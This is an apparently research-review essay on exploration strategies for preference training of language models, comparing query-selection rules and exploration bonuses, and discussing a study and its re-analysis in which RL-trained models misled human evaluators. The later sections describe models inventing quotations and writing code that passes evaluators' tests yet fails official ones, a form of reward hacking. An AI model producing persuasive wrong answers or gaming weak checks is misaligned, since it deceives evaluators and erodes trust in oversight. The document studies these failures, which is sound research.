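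Only part of the tenfold saving over offline training comes from the choice of pairs. The method also updates the reward model and the language model after every batch, and it adds a small positive constant to the training signal, which stops performance from collapsing. A version that kept both features but picked two of the 16 candidates at random also did much better than offline training, though not as well as the full method.

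The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues had 200,000 training prompts, with one label for each. They fitted the results to a curve in which n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

They project from this that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. Their curve approaches 100% as labels accumulate, so they assume that performance never levels off below that. In the 2024 study, the curves for all four rules appeared to level off, and Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest the reward model's limited capacity as the cause.

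Infomax selects comparisons for the information they would provide, so it is not strictly a form of optimism. High scores affect its selections only indirectly, because training moves the language model toward high-scoring answers and the 16 candidates come from that model. If the reward models overrate a persuasive style, that style will become common among the candidates, but infomax will select it only while the reward models disagree about how it compares with another answer. Infomax's tenfold saving therefore does not establish that optimism would save as much.

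### Harder to judge, or only more different

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The comment says that about 20% of our water comes from foods such as lettuce and melons. The most informative pair of responses, "positive" and "Neutral", is quick to read but hard to judge. The comment merely states a fact, which favors "Neutral", but the prompt allowed only positive or negative. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether accuracy or following the instruction matters more, and that disagreement would be irreducible noise.

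The reading-comprehension question asks what an article gives as the main reason for Executive Order 6102, a 1933 measure against hoarding gold. Both answers in the most informative pair give the right reason, that the order freed the Federal Reserve to increase the money supply. One supports this with three bullet points, the last of which confuses the order with an earlier proclamation. The other quotes the article and explains the rule that gold had to back 40% of the notes in circulation. A rater who checks the details has reason to choose the answer with the quotation, but one who skims might prefer the bullet points.

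The answers in each informative pair clearly differ more than those in the uninformative pairs, and the pair about the gold order is also harder to judge. But the uninformative pairs are a poor baseline because each contains two versions of the same answer, so no choice between them could be a serious mistake. The relevant comparison is between infomax pairs and random pairs, and the examples don't show that infomax pairs are harder to judge.

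They also come from the start of training, before the reward models had been trained on any labels. The models' disagreement therefore came from their random starting values and may have reflected little more than how differently the language model represents the two texts. Once the reward models have learned the obvious differences from labels, they could disagree most about a different kind of pair.

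The walking problem is the paper's only example of answers from fully trained models. The offline-trained model made an algebra mistake, while the model trained with exploration answered correctly. This is one hand-picked case, but it runs against the worry that exploration favors elaborate wrong answers.

### One simulated rater labels the answers and scores the result

In each of these Google DeepMind studies, a single simulated rater supplies every label and scores the final evaluation, so its preferences determine which outputs count as good. The rater is a reward model trained on real human choices, built on Gemini Pro in the 2024 study and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the 2026 study. If that training led it to overrate a confident tone, the selection rule that needed the fewest labels to train a language model to sound confident would appear the most efficient.

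The simulated rater's choices are partly random. On held-out data, the 2024 version agreed with the human label about 75% of the time. When it labels the same pair twice, the labels match 62% of the time on average, as they would if it preferred one answer by roughly three to one. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret this variation as disagreement among different people. But the randomness depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it doesn't increase when an answer is long, technical or tedious to check, as a person's errors might. Both studies also measure quality only by the rater's own scores, so they can't detect whether raters consistently err in one direction. The second and third steps of the claim, that raters misjudge the selected answers more often and that their mistakes share a direction, therefore remain untested.

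The choice of models also makes such a test harder. Both teams made the simulated rater much larger than the model in training so that the rater's choices would be complex, like people's. The worry about exploration applies to the opposite situation, where the answers become too sophisticated for the rater to check.

### Results when something else does the scoring

The advantage of uncertain queries is less consistent in some experiments that score the trained model by a different standard from the one that produced the labels. Melikidze and colleagues had a large language model judge pairs of answers from a pool of 30 models. They used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which they tested on four benchmarks, including math problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. They also trained a separate reward model on the same labels and tested it on RewardBench 2. The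 table gives the improvement over the starting model for four of their rules.

| Rule | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By that standard, infomax and double Thompson sampling both produced worse language models than random pairs did. Double Thompson sampling often compares two strong answers, and such close comparisons give a noisy signal. They introduce a reversed version that pairs the best answer according to one draw with the worst according to another, which makes the contrast clearer.

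This result is about noisy labels more than biased ones, and it partly reflects the training algorithm. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better with two alternative algorithms, though only on large datasets. The result still matters for the claim because double Thompson sampling tends to select pairs in which both answers look strong. A good answer paired with a persuasive wrong one that the reward models overrate would look like such a pair. The experiment doesn't show how the rules compare when the judge is weak.

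Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, argue that the right rule for choosing which answers to compare depends on who rates them. Users of a live service should get good answers while the system learns, so double Thompson sampling suits them. Paid raters can compare bad answers as long as the labels help the model learn. For paid rating, their method, SEA, takes the answer that one randomly chosen reward model scores highest and pairs it with the candidate for which the reward models disagree most about which of the two is better.

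*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses that rule and also selects the prompts. Each reward model in an ensemble picks the best of 20 candidates. Prompts on which these picks vary widely go to the labeler, and the ensemble labels the rest. On a small Qwen model, AERO had a win rate of 15.3% with 31,500 labels, compared with 14.2% for SEA with 45,300 and 12.9% for passive exploration with 64,000. A different AI judge from the one that supplied the labels decided these wins, with a correction for length. The saving in labels therefore held under a second judge, a test the Google DeepMind studies did not run, but both AI judges could still overrate persuasive answers. On one of the other two models, the leading methods were too close to separate.

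AERO also discards pairs as inherently ambiguous when its ensemble predicts a win rate between roughly 29% and 71%. Once the reward models had learned that the persuasive answer wins 62% of the time, the filter would discard that pair. But it would keep the pair if a stronger bias pushed the predicted win rate above 71%, because it doesn't test whether a preference is biased. With a true gap of 1, this happens when the bias exceeds about 1.9. Removing the filter lowered performance only slightly.

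### The assumption that judging is easier than writing

Singhal and colleagues used a deterministic reward model as their labeler and name noisy or real human feedback as future work. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), which presents another method for reducing queries, also leaves full training with human raters for later.

The case for expecting these results to carry over to people assumes that rating an answer is easier than writing one. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it is, just as checking a solution to a hard puzzle can be easier than finding it. A model might generate millions of ideas, one of them ingenious, and enough human feedback could identify it. Liu and colleagues make the same argument. If it holds, raters can contribute most by judging uncertain answers.

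Two years later, Asghari and colleagues predicted that comparisons will become too hard for people. They don't treat this as an objection to their method, but the prediction undermines the earlier assumption for answers beyond what a rater could have written, where exploration would be most valuable.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports a small human study with the kind of measurement that would test this. Participants in a robot task called Coffee first saw examples of behavior chosen under a known true reward. They then answered ten queries for each of two tasks, and the system updated its estimates after every response. Some participants also read an explanation naming the feature that the system still had to learn about. Because the researchers had fixed the true reward in advance, they could check what the system learned from people's answers against a standard that didn't depend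 on those answers.

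## Exploration bonuses and the responses they produce

Infomax and double Thompson sampling use an ensemble of reward models to choose among many candidate answers. An exploration bonus needs neither an ensemble nor many candidates, because it works through the language model's own training. The formulas that most researchers train with contain no measure of uncertainty, so we need to check whether the bonus produces answers that are uncertain.

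### From an optimistic reward model to one extra term

Three groups published closely related bonuses in May 2024. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) introduced SELM, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues) introduced XPO, and *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues) introduced VPO.

The shared idea is that many different reward models fit the same choices equally well. Ordinary fitting may settle on any of them. The optimistic version prefers one under which some answer, perhaps one that no rater has seen, would score very highly:

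maximize: fit to the raters' choices + α × best-case value

The best-case value is the highest average score, after subtracting the KL penalty, that any language model could reach under that reward model. The constant α sets how optimistic the exploration is.

Solving this directly would mean optimizing a language model inside every step of fitting the reward model, so the researchers eliminate the reward model by algebra. Write q(y) for an answer's probability under the reference model and p(y) for its probability under the best language model for the reward r. In these symbols, Li and Yan's exact solution of the KL-penalized objective is:

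p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranged, r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + β log Z, so every language model implies a set of scores. Z is the same for all answers to a prompt and drops out of the gap between two scores, which is all that the Bradley-Terry formula needs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, uses this to train a language model on the choices without a separate reward model. DPO repeated over several rounds of fresh answers is the usual passive baseline for these bonuses.

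The same substitution simplifies the bonus. The best-case value works out at β log Z. SELM subtracts the average score of the reference model's own answers, which is β log Z plus β times the average of log(p/q). The two β log Z terms cancel and, apart from a constant, this remains:

maximize: fit to the raters' choices − αβ × (average of log p(y) over the reference model's answers)

The objective about optimistic scores reduces to one that lowers the probability of answers the reference model tends to give. XPO derives nearly the same term with a different proof. VPO gives the best-case value a positive or negative sign, so the same method can be optimistic or pessimistic.

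Because probabilities sum to one, any probability that some answers lose goes to others. In an invented example, a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference model gives 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the labels so far have moved the model to 80%, 18% and 2%. If training could adjust each answer independently, SELM's term would push each implied score in proportion to p − q, the model's probability minus the reference model's, which is −0.10, +0.09 and +0.01. The second and third answers have both doubled in probability, yet the second gets nine times the push. Before the model has moved, p equals q and the push is zero.

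SELM's term therefore pushes the model further in the direction the labels have already moved it. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength because, by their analysis, plain DPO drifts toward unseen answers indiscriminately, while SELM favors those with high implied scores. But if early labels favored a persuasive style, the term would also speed up the shift toward it. Their measurements are consistent with this reading, since a larger α produced answers concentrated at higher scores from PairRM, the small ranking model that supplied all the labels.

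To avoid lowering the probability of good answers, several groups compute the bonus only on answers the rater rejected. This shortcut makes the bonus depend even more on the labels. If a biased rater rejects a plain correct answer in favor of a persuasive wrong one, DPO lowers the correct answer's probability and the bonus lowers it further. This follows from the formula, but the experiments do not test it.

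### What XPO's proof promises

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a nearly optimal model with a number of comparisons that grows polynomially with coverability. Coverability is small when a single fixed mixture of answers would include, at a reasonable rate, everything any candidate model might write. The guarantee holds even if the reference model almost never gives the best answer. Halving the remaining error takes about four times as many comparisons.

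They prove the opposite for passive exploration with a two-answer example. The better answer is worth 1 and the other 0.5, and the reference model's probability of giving the better one shrinks exponentially as β falls. There is a constant probability that online DPO makes no progress for ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds, because both samples are the worse answer every time. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

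The number of comparisons in XPO's guarantee still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Chen and colleagues' SE-POPO reduces this to polynomial growth, and its bonus is based on the predicted chance of winning a comparison instead of the reward itself. Both proofs assume that raters choose according to the true reward, so if a rater is biased, they guarantee only fast convergence to what that rater prefers.

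XPO's theory analyzes an algorithm that takes one answer from the current model and one from the reference model, but its experiment takes both from the current model. Xie and colleagues warn that this can stop exploration when β is small, and the algorithm in Li and Yan's counterexample fails in this way. There may still be a good practical reason for it. When Chen and colleagues compared the two arrangements using DPO, drawing one answer from the reference model gave a lower final win rate, 89.4% against 91.2%. A trained model nearly always beats its own starting point, so it learns little from comparisons with it.

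Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a preference model as the simulated rater. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers and the win rate is corrected for length, XPO scored 29.4% and DPO 27.3%. They caution that changing the random seed can move such win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than the 2.1-point difference between the two methods.

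### A bonus that cancels itself

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* shows that the bonus in its basic form does nothing under the KL penalty. If a reward model adds 5 to every score, the best-case value rises by 5, but the gaps between answers stay the same, so the fit to the choices and the resulting language model don't change. The reward model can therefore get the whole bonus without favoring any new answer. In the algebra, the bonus term becomes the logarithm of a sum of probabilities, which is log 1, or zero.

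For a broad family of other measures of distance from the reference model, the paper proves that the basic bonus is largest when the current model equals the reference model. The bonus is therefore counterproductive, because it pulls training back toward answers that raters have already seen many of.

The paper also reports results for models trained with this basic form. With the KL penalty, the results matched DPO's exactly because the training objective is the same. With Hellinger distance, one of the alternatives, a Llama model's win rate fell from 71.1% without the bonus to 68.2% with it.

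SELM, XPO and VPO avoid this problem because each alters the basic form. SELM subtracts the reference model's average score, so adding 5 to every score gains nothing. VPO fixes the zero point by assuming a set of answers whose average score is zero. In practice it uses rejected answers, although nothing guarantees that their average is zero. XPO relies on a relation between scores and probabilities that holds only for the KL penalty.

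The paper's own General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) starts from a different requirement: the less often earlier models gave an answer, the more the bonus must favor it. Since that history is hard to compute, the reference model stands in for it. The simplest version under the KL penalty is:

bonus = −(average of p(y) over the reference model's answers)

The average weights each answer by q(y), so common answers count most against the model. In the three-answer example, this term pushes the implied scores by about −0.07, +0.07 and +0.01 at the starting point, moving probability away from the dominant answer before the model receives any labels. Two further versions replace −p with other functions that decrease as p rises. The trained forms of SELM, XPO and VPO are also special cases of the framework, so in practice GEB is closer to a family of alternatives than to a fix for methods that had failed.

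### What the trained models wrote

These experiments used a reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, in place of human raters. After three rounds under the KL penalty, models trained with GEB gave more answers that were improbable under the reference model than models trained with DPO did. This is direct evidence that the bonus changes which answers the rater sees.

The wording changed very little. Distinct-2, the number of distinct two-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of two-word sequences, was 0.2700 for DPO and between 0.2694 and 0.2738 for the three versions of GEB. For four-word sequences, the figures were 0.8418 for DPO and 0.8420 to 0.8448 for GEB. The extra answers were also about as coherent as DPO's. GPT-4 graded coherence from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (nonsense), and the averages were 1.24 for DPO and 1.08 to 1.32 for GEB.

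GEB produced modestly higher win rates against the starting model than DPO did. Over five runs, a Mistral model's win rate was 77.5% with DPO and between 79.6% and 80.6% with GEB, while a Llama model's was 72.9% with DPO and between 73.9% and 74.6% with GEB. Across both models and three distance measures, 13 of 18 comparisons with DPO were significant at the 5% level. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as judge and only the Llama model tested, DPO's score of 25.7% fell within GEB's range of 24.9% to 28.3%.

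The older bonuses did less well in the same tests. SELM, XPO and VPO each beat DPO on one of the two base models and lost to it on the other.

It is also unclear how much of GEB's gain comes from better comparisons. XPO switched off its bonus for the last of its three updates, which makes sense because no more labels would be collected afterward. GEB's algorithm includes the bonus in every update, so its final model may differ from the baseline because of the bonus itself as well as the labels the bonus helped to collect.

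If bonuses were teaching models the simulated rater's mistakes, benchmarks with fixed answers might show it. Results on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, give little sign of this. XPO scored 59.7 against DPO's 61.8 in Xie and colleagues' experiment, and SELM was within 0.1 points of DPO on both of its base models. On grade-school math, XPO scored 76.0% and DPO 72.9%. Most of these results come from single runs, and a multiple-choice test would miss a tendency to write persuasive errors in longer answers.

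### When a verifier supplies the labels

The strongest result for exploration comes from an experiment in which a polished layout could not affect the labels, because a program checked each answer. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* reports training on math problems that its reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, rarely solved. The researchers started with 17,000 problems and removed about 5,000 that the model could solve within two attempts. Each training pair consisted of one correct and one wrong response.

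The table gives pass@16, the percentage of test problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

| Test | DPO | GEB (range of three versions) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.80 | 92.80–93.00 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.78 | 64.59–65.78 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.23 | 28.23–29.48 |
| Average | 56.94 | 61.87–62.75 |

In this experiment, the answers that the reference model seldom gives include the correct ones, and the verifier marks them correct. The experiment is therefore a good test of how much exploration can help, and it is evidence against the view that improbable answers are generally bad. It doesn't test how a person with no time to check the algebra would rate the same unfamiliar solutions. Pass@16 also rewards variety among the attempts, so the accuracy of a single attempt could improve by less.

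### Low probability as a stand-in for uncertainty

How improbable an answer is under the reference model differs from how uncertain the reward model's score for it is. The two should match most closely in the first round after labeling begins, because all the labels then are for answers from the reference model, and few of them cover answers it rarely produces.

If the reference model stays fixed, as it did in XPO's experiment, an answer's low probability under that model becomes a weaker sign in later rounds that similar answers have few labels. By the third round, the simulated rater had compared many answers from the updated models. Such an answer could still be improbable under the original model even though the rater had labeled many like it. SELM avoids some of this problem by using each round's model as the reference for the next.

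Even at the start, an improbable text can have a familiar meaning. A model that always gives the same explanation may phrase it in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, and a reward model could score them all confidently. A probable answer can also have an uncertain score, as with the disputed one-word replies to Asghari and colleagues' sentiment question.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, similarly object that bonuses based on the language model's own probabilities mostly encourage it to differ from earlier versions of itself, with no guarantee that exploration follows the reward model's confidence. Their alternative, COPO, estimates how often the collected data contains a given prompt and answer, and adds a bonus proportional to 1/√(count + a constant). With the constant set to 1, an answer seen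 99 times gets a tenth of the bonus of an unseen one. A count comes closer to measuring missing data, but exact repeats of long texts are so rare that a small network has to estimate the count from similar texts.

The most faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty also takes the most computation. The optimistic algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* searches its class of reward functions for two that agree closely on past comparisons but disagree as much as possible about the new pair. The size of that disagreement, relative to their disagreement on past comparisons, sets the bonus. This captures epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense, but finding the two functions is a hard optimization problem that recurs in every round, and the paper offers a second algorithm partly to avoid it.

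The experiments with SELM, XPO and GEB do not report whether separately trained reward models disagreed more about the answers the bonus produced. Until someone measures that, low reference probability only partly supports the first step of the claim. It shows that the bonuses can send raters less familiar text, but it does not show that the value of that text is in doubt.

### A bonus based on past comparisons

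*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (May 2026) offers a compromise called DEPO. It represents each answer by the language model's internal activations, averaged over the answer's tokens (the word fragments that the model writes one at a time) and compressed to 512 numbers. A pair is then the difference ψ between two such lists. DEPO keeps a running matrix V of the directions in which past pairs differed and computes:

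uncertainty = γ × √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where γ sets the overall scale. Suppose 1,000 past pairs differed only in one direction and 10 only in another, with all differences of size 1. With V starting from the identity matrix, a new pair has an uncertainty of 0.03γ if it differs in the first direction and 0.30γ in the second. What counts is how much labeled data resembles the pair, whatever the probability of either answer.

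DEPO's experiments used a reward model as the simulated rater. After three rounds, DEPO's comparisons were spread most evenly over the 512 feature dimensions, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, compared with 0.77 for SE-POPO, 0.75 for XPO and 0.73 for DPO. This is the most direct comparison of what the methods collected, and it suggests that the older bonuses broadened the data slightly. However, the measure isn't neutral, because DEPO's bonus uses the same features. The win rate on held-out prompts was 74.1% for DEPO, 73.2% for SE-POPO, 72.9% for XPO and 72.5% for DPO.

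The uncertainty measure may deserve little of the credit. The theoretical bonus favors new answers in proportion to their uncertainty, but computing it requires fresh samples throughout training. To save time, the practical version works only on stored pairs, each with a fixed uncertainty b, and adds this term:

σ(β log(p(y)/q(y)) + b)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and y is the pair's second answer. Because b is fixed, it only changes how strongly the term raises the probability of the stored answer and can't direct the model to a new one. At the default setting, b is typically about 0.02, which changes that strength by less than 2%.

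DEPO also did well in a programming experiment where tests replaced the simulated rater and the program that passed more of them was labeled as preferred. After training with DEPO, a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% after training with DPO. XPO scored between the two at every level. As in the math experiment, exploration helped when the labels reflected correctness, although the gain was smallest on hard problems.

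### Do the bonuses make answers longer?

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with every token added. Suppose an ordinary 400-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, for a total log-probability of −200. A strange 50-token answer averaging −3 per token has a total of −150. The long ordinary answer therefore counts as less explored than the short strange one when exploration is measured by total probability.

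The objectives of SELM, XPO and SE-POPO use the total log-probability of an answer, without dividing by its length. These totals can be large: for stability, XPO's code limits the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities to between −500 and 500 in the exploration term. GEB's formulas also use whole-answer probabilities. Taken literally, its −p version would be effectively zero for any answer of normal length, where p might be e^(−200), so the code may well rescale it. DEPO averages over tokens when it measures uncertainty, but the probability ratio in its bonus is for the whole answer.

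Answer length complicates the evidence that GEB produces improbable answers. If its answers were longer than DPO's, their total probability under the reference model would be lower even if each sentence were just as probable. The paper does not report the average lengths needed to check this.

Chen and colleagues measured length and found that models trained with XPO and SE-POPO wrote slightly longer answers than those trained with DPO. They attribute this to the bonus, which rewards lowering the log-ratio of stored answers and, in their view, inherently favors longer responses. A plausible mechanism is that lowering the probability of a stored answer, which includes its end marker, makes the model less likely to stop at that point, so it writes more. Both explanations are inferences, since no experiment isolated the effect.

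The next table gives average answer lengths in characters on AlpacaEval 2 after the third round. PairRM simulated the rater for SELM, and a reward model called GRM-Llama3-8B did so for XPO and SE-POPO.

| Method | Base model | Before these rounds | DPO | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | 1,752 | 1,717 | 1,694 |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,899 | 1,930 | 1,948 |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 1,182 | 2,257 | 2,346 |
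| SE-POPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 1,182 | 2,257 | 2,358 |

XPO's answers were 4% longer than DPO's, and SE-POPO's were 4.5% longer. The gaps were wider after the second round, at 8% and 13%. SELM, whose bonus term is almost identical to XPO's, made answers 1% shorter on one base model and 1% longer on the other, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for bonuses to lengthen answers.

Passive training had a much larger effect on length. DPO alone nearly doubled the length of the Llama-3-8B-SFT model's answers, which accounts for over 90% of the increase seen with SE-POPO. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that reward models tend to favor long answers, so the labels are the more likely cause.

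Chen and colleagues suspect that the full version of SE-POPO's bonus would remove the extra length. The full version has a second term, computed on fresh samples from the current model, that should favor shorter answers. They dropped this term because generating samples during training was too slow, and they left testing the full version to future work.

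## The study in which trained models misled human evaluators, and its re-analysis

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used 150 hours of human evaluation to test whether people are misled by the answers that preference training produces, which a simulated rater can't show. People approved more of the models' outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then found faults in the training setup that could account for much of the effect. The dispute is about whether and why raters misjudge some answers. Neither team used optimistic exploration, so it remains open whether exploration sends raters more of those answers.

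### Two tasks with known right answers

One task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

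For each task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tried two reward models on the reading questions. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier experiment. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models.

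The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators', close to the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators themselves. The correlation was only 0.49 for the full set of tests, which measured whether a program was actually correct.

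People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and Wen and colleagues had dismissed candidates who did badly in a trial phase, particularly those who simply agreed with the model.

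### Approval rose and accuracy did not

In the table, an error means accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. The last column covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
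| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The 58.5% matters most for the distinction between random label error and rater bias. If half the model's answers are right, which is roughly the case here, then:

error rate = 50% + ½ × (approval of wrong answers − approval of right answers)

Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. At 58.5%, evaluators approved wrong answers about 17 points more often than right ones, whereas before training they had favored right answers by about 14 points. Random mistakes alone would not produce that reversal. With the general reward model, the evaluators' preference for right answers shrank from about 18 points to 4 but did not reverse, so the evidence of a consistent bias toward wrong answers is weaker.

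The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual evaluators in the three settings, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the increase. Evaluators also worked at least as hard on the model's output after training as before. On the reading questions they used the full three minutes in both cases, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

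Evaluators also stated how confident they were. After the models were trained, evaluators marked more wrong reading answers as correct with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase was mainly in wrong answers marked correct with 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know that difficult code usually hides a bug. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their payment scheme discouraged people from choosing "unsure". If the pattern holds, raters asked to flag doubtful cases would miss many of the most damaging mistakes.

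The evaluators judged one output at a time and only for correctness, whereas raters usually compare two outputs and may also consider clarity or tone. A persuasive wrong answer could be easier to spot beside a correct one, or raters could prefer it because it reads better.

### How the outputs changed

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more believable. Asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with made-up quotations full of economic estimates. One evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. The trained model also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it argued more consistently. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice.

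Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests and still failed much of the official set. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. The untrained model's program had a clearly labeled checking function in which evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions instead, so the evaluator relied on tests, all of which passed.

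Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded correctness itself. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On the reading questions, this training did not reward good arguments, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". On programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the models learned to mislead more from the flawed rewards than from optimization itself.

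### Stories cut off after 482 tokens

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on this work and began by rerunning its code on the reading questions with the general reward model. They reproduced the main pattern in training, in which reward rose as accuracy slipped. They also found that their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had published chose B 88.5% of the time.

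Chandna and colleagues found the explanation in the preprocessing code, which kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average passage. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. GPT-4o, which had answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, judged that 86–88% of the shortened examples did not. A model that guessed on 87% of two-way questions and answered the rest correctly would score only about 57%.

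The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. Since the trained model was unlikely to find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognize it, the trained model could raise its reward mainly by arguing more persuasively.

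Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these conditions. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, even though that model saw the story's opening, so a reader could not have worked out the actual setup from the list.

The programming setup had similar but milder faults. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit favors dense code, which might partly explain why the trained model's programs were harder to read. Still, Chandna and colleagues wrote in the December 2025 version of the critique that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect. The programming result is therefore the more reliable part of the original study, although its reward was deliberately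 weak and used only two tests.

### One rerun with several changes

For the repaired experiment, Chandna and colleagues gave both the trained model and the reward model the whole story. This required a model that could handle longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas in the original experiment it answered first and then justified its answer. They rewrote the reward model's instructions to describe a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the story, which would help a judge catch invented evidence.

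In the re-analysis, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. Reward rose along with accuracy, so the model was no longer gaining reward without improving at the task.

A further run kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the missing text had prevented learning. But reward hacking, defined as reward rising while accuracy falls, didn't return. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have been enough to remove it, though Chandna and colleagues didn't test which. This result is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

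Their definition is also narrower than the original finding. It excludes a model whose accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments grow more convincing, though such a model would mislead evaluators in just the way Wen and colleagues describe.

No people judged the repaired model's answers, so nobody knows how convincing its remaining mistakes are. If evaluators still approved 70% of wrong answers, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of questions at the repaired model's 72% accuracy, compared with 35% at 50% accuracy. Users would receive far fewer wrong answers, even though evaluators would be no better at detecting them.

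The rerun covered one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, because it was also trained without the story, but they didn't rerun that setting or retrain the programming model. They cite a limited academic budget, since each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

### The reply from the original team

In a reply that appeared with the December 2025 version, Wen and colleagues describe their original study as a model organism, an experiment that deliberately creates the conditions for a failure in order to study it. In their view, flawed reward models were part of the design. They still call the result unintended because they did not prompt the model to deceive, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception, but they accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

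They defend the missing story by saying it simulates raters who have too little time to check a long source. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford the computing power to avoid this.

Chandna and colleagues answer that the earlier experiments this setup was modeled on gave judges other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. The reward models in this study had neither.

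The reply is more convincing about raters than about the model in training. Real raters do judge long answers without reading every source, and a reward model that learns from them may miss the same errors. A developer has much less reason to train a model on questions the model mostly cannot answer. The paper also presented its pipeline as standard practice, which is a stronger claim than showing that misleading behavior can emerge under flawed conditions. Researchers continue to build on the paper, and a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), calls it the closest prior result.

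### Checkability as a possible cause of rater bias

Both teams accept that the misleading answers to reading questions appeared where the trained model usually couldn't find the correct answer and the reward model couldn't check it. In the worked example, the wrong answer won only if the rater's bias exceeded the true gap in value. A judge who can't see the evidence sees no gap, so even a slight preference for confident prose decides the comparison. Lang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about raters who see only part of what an agent did.

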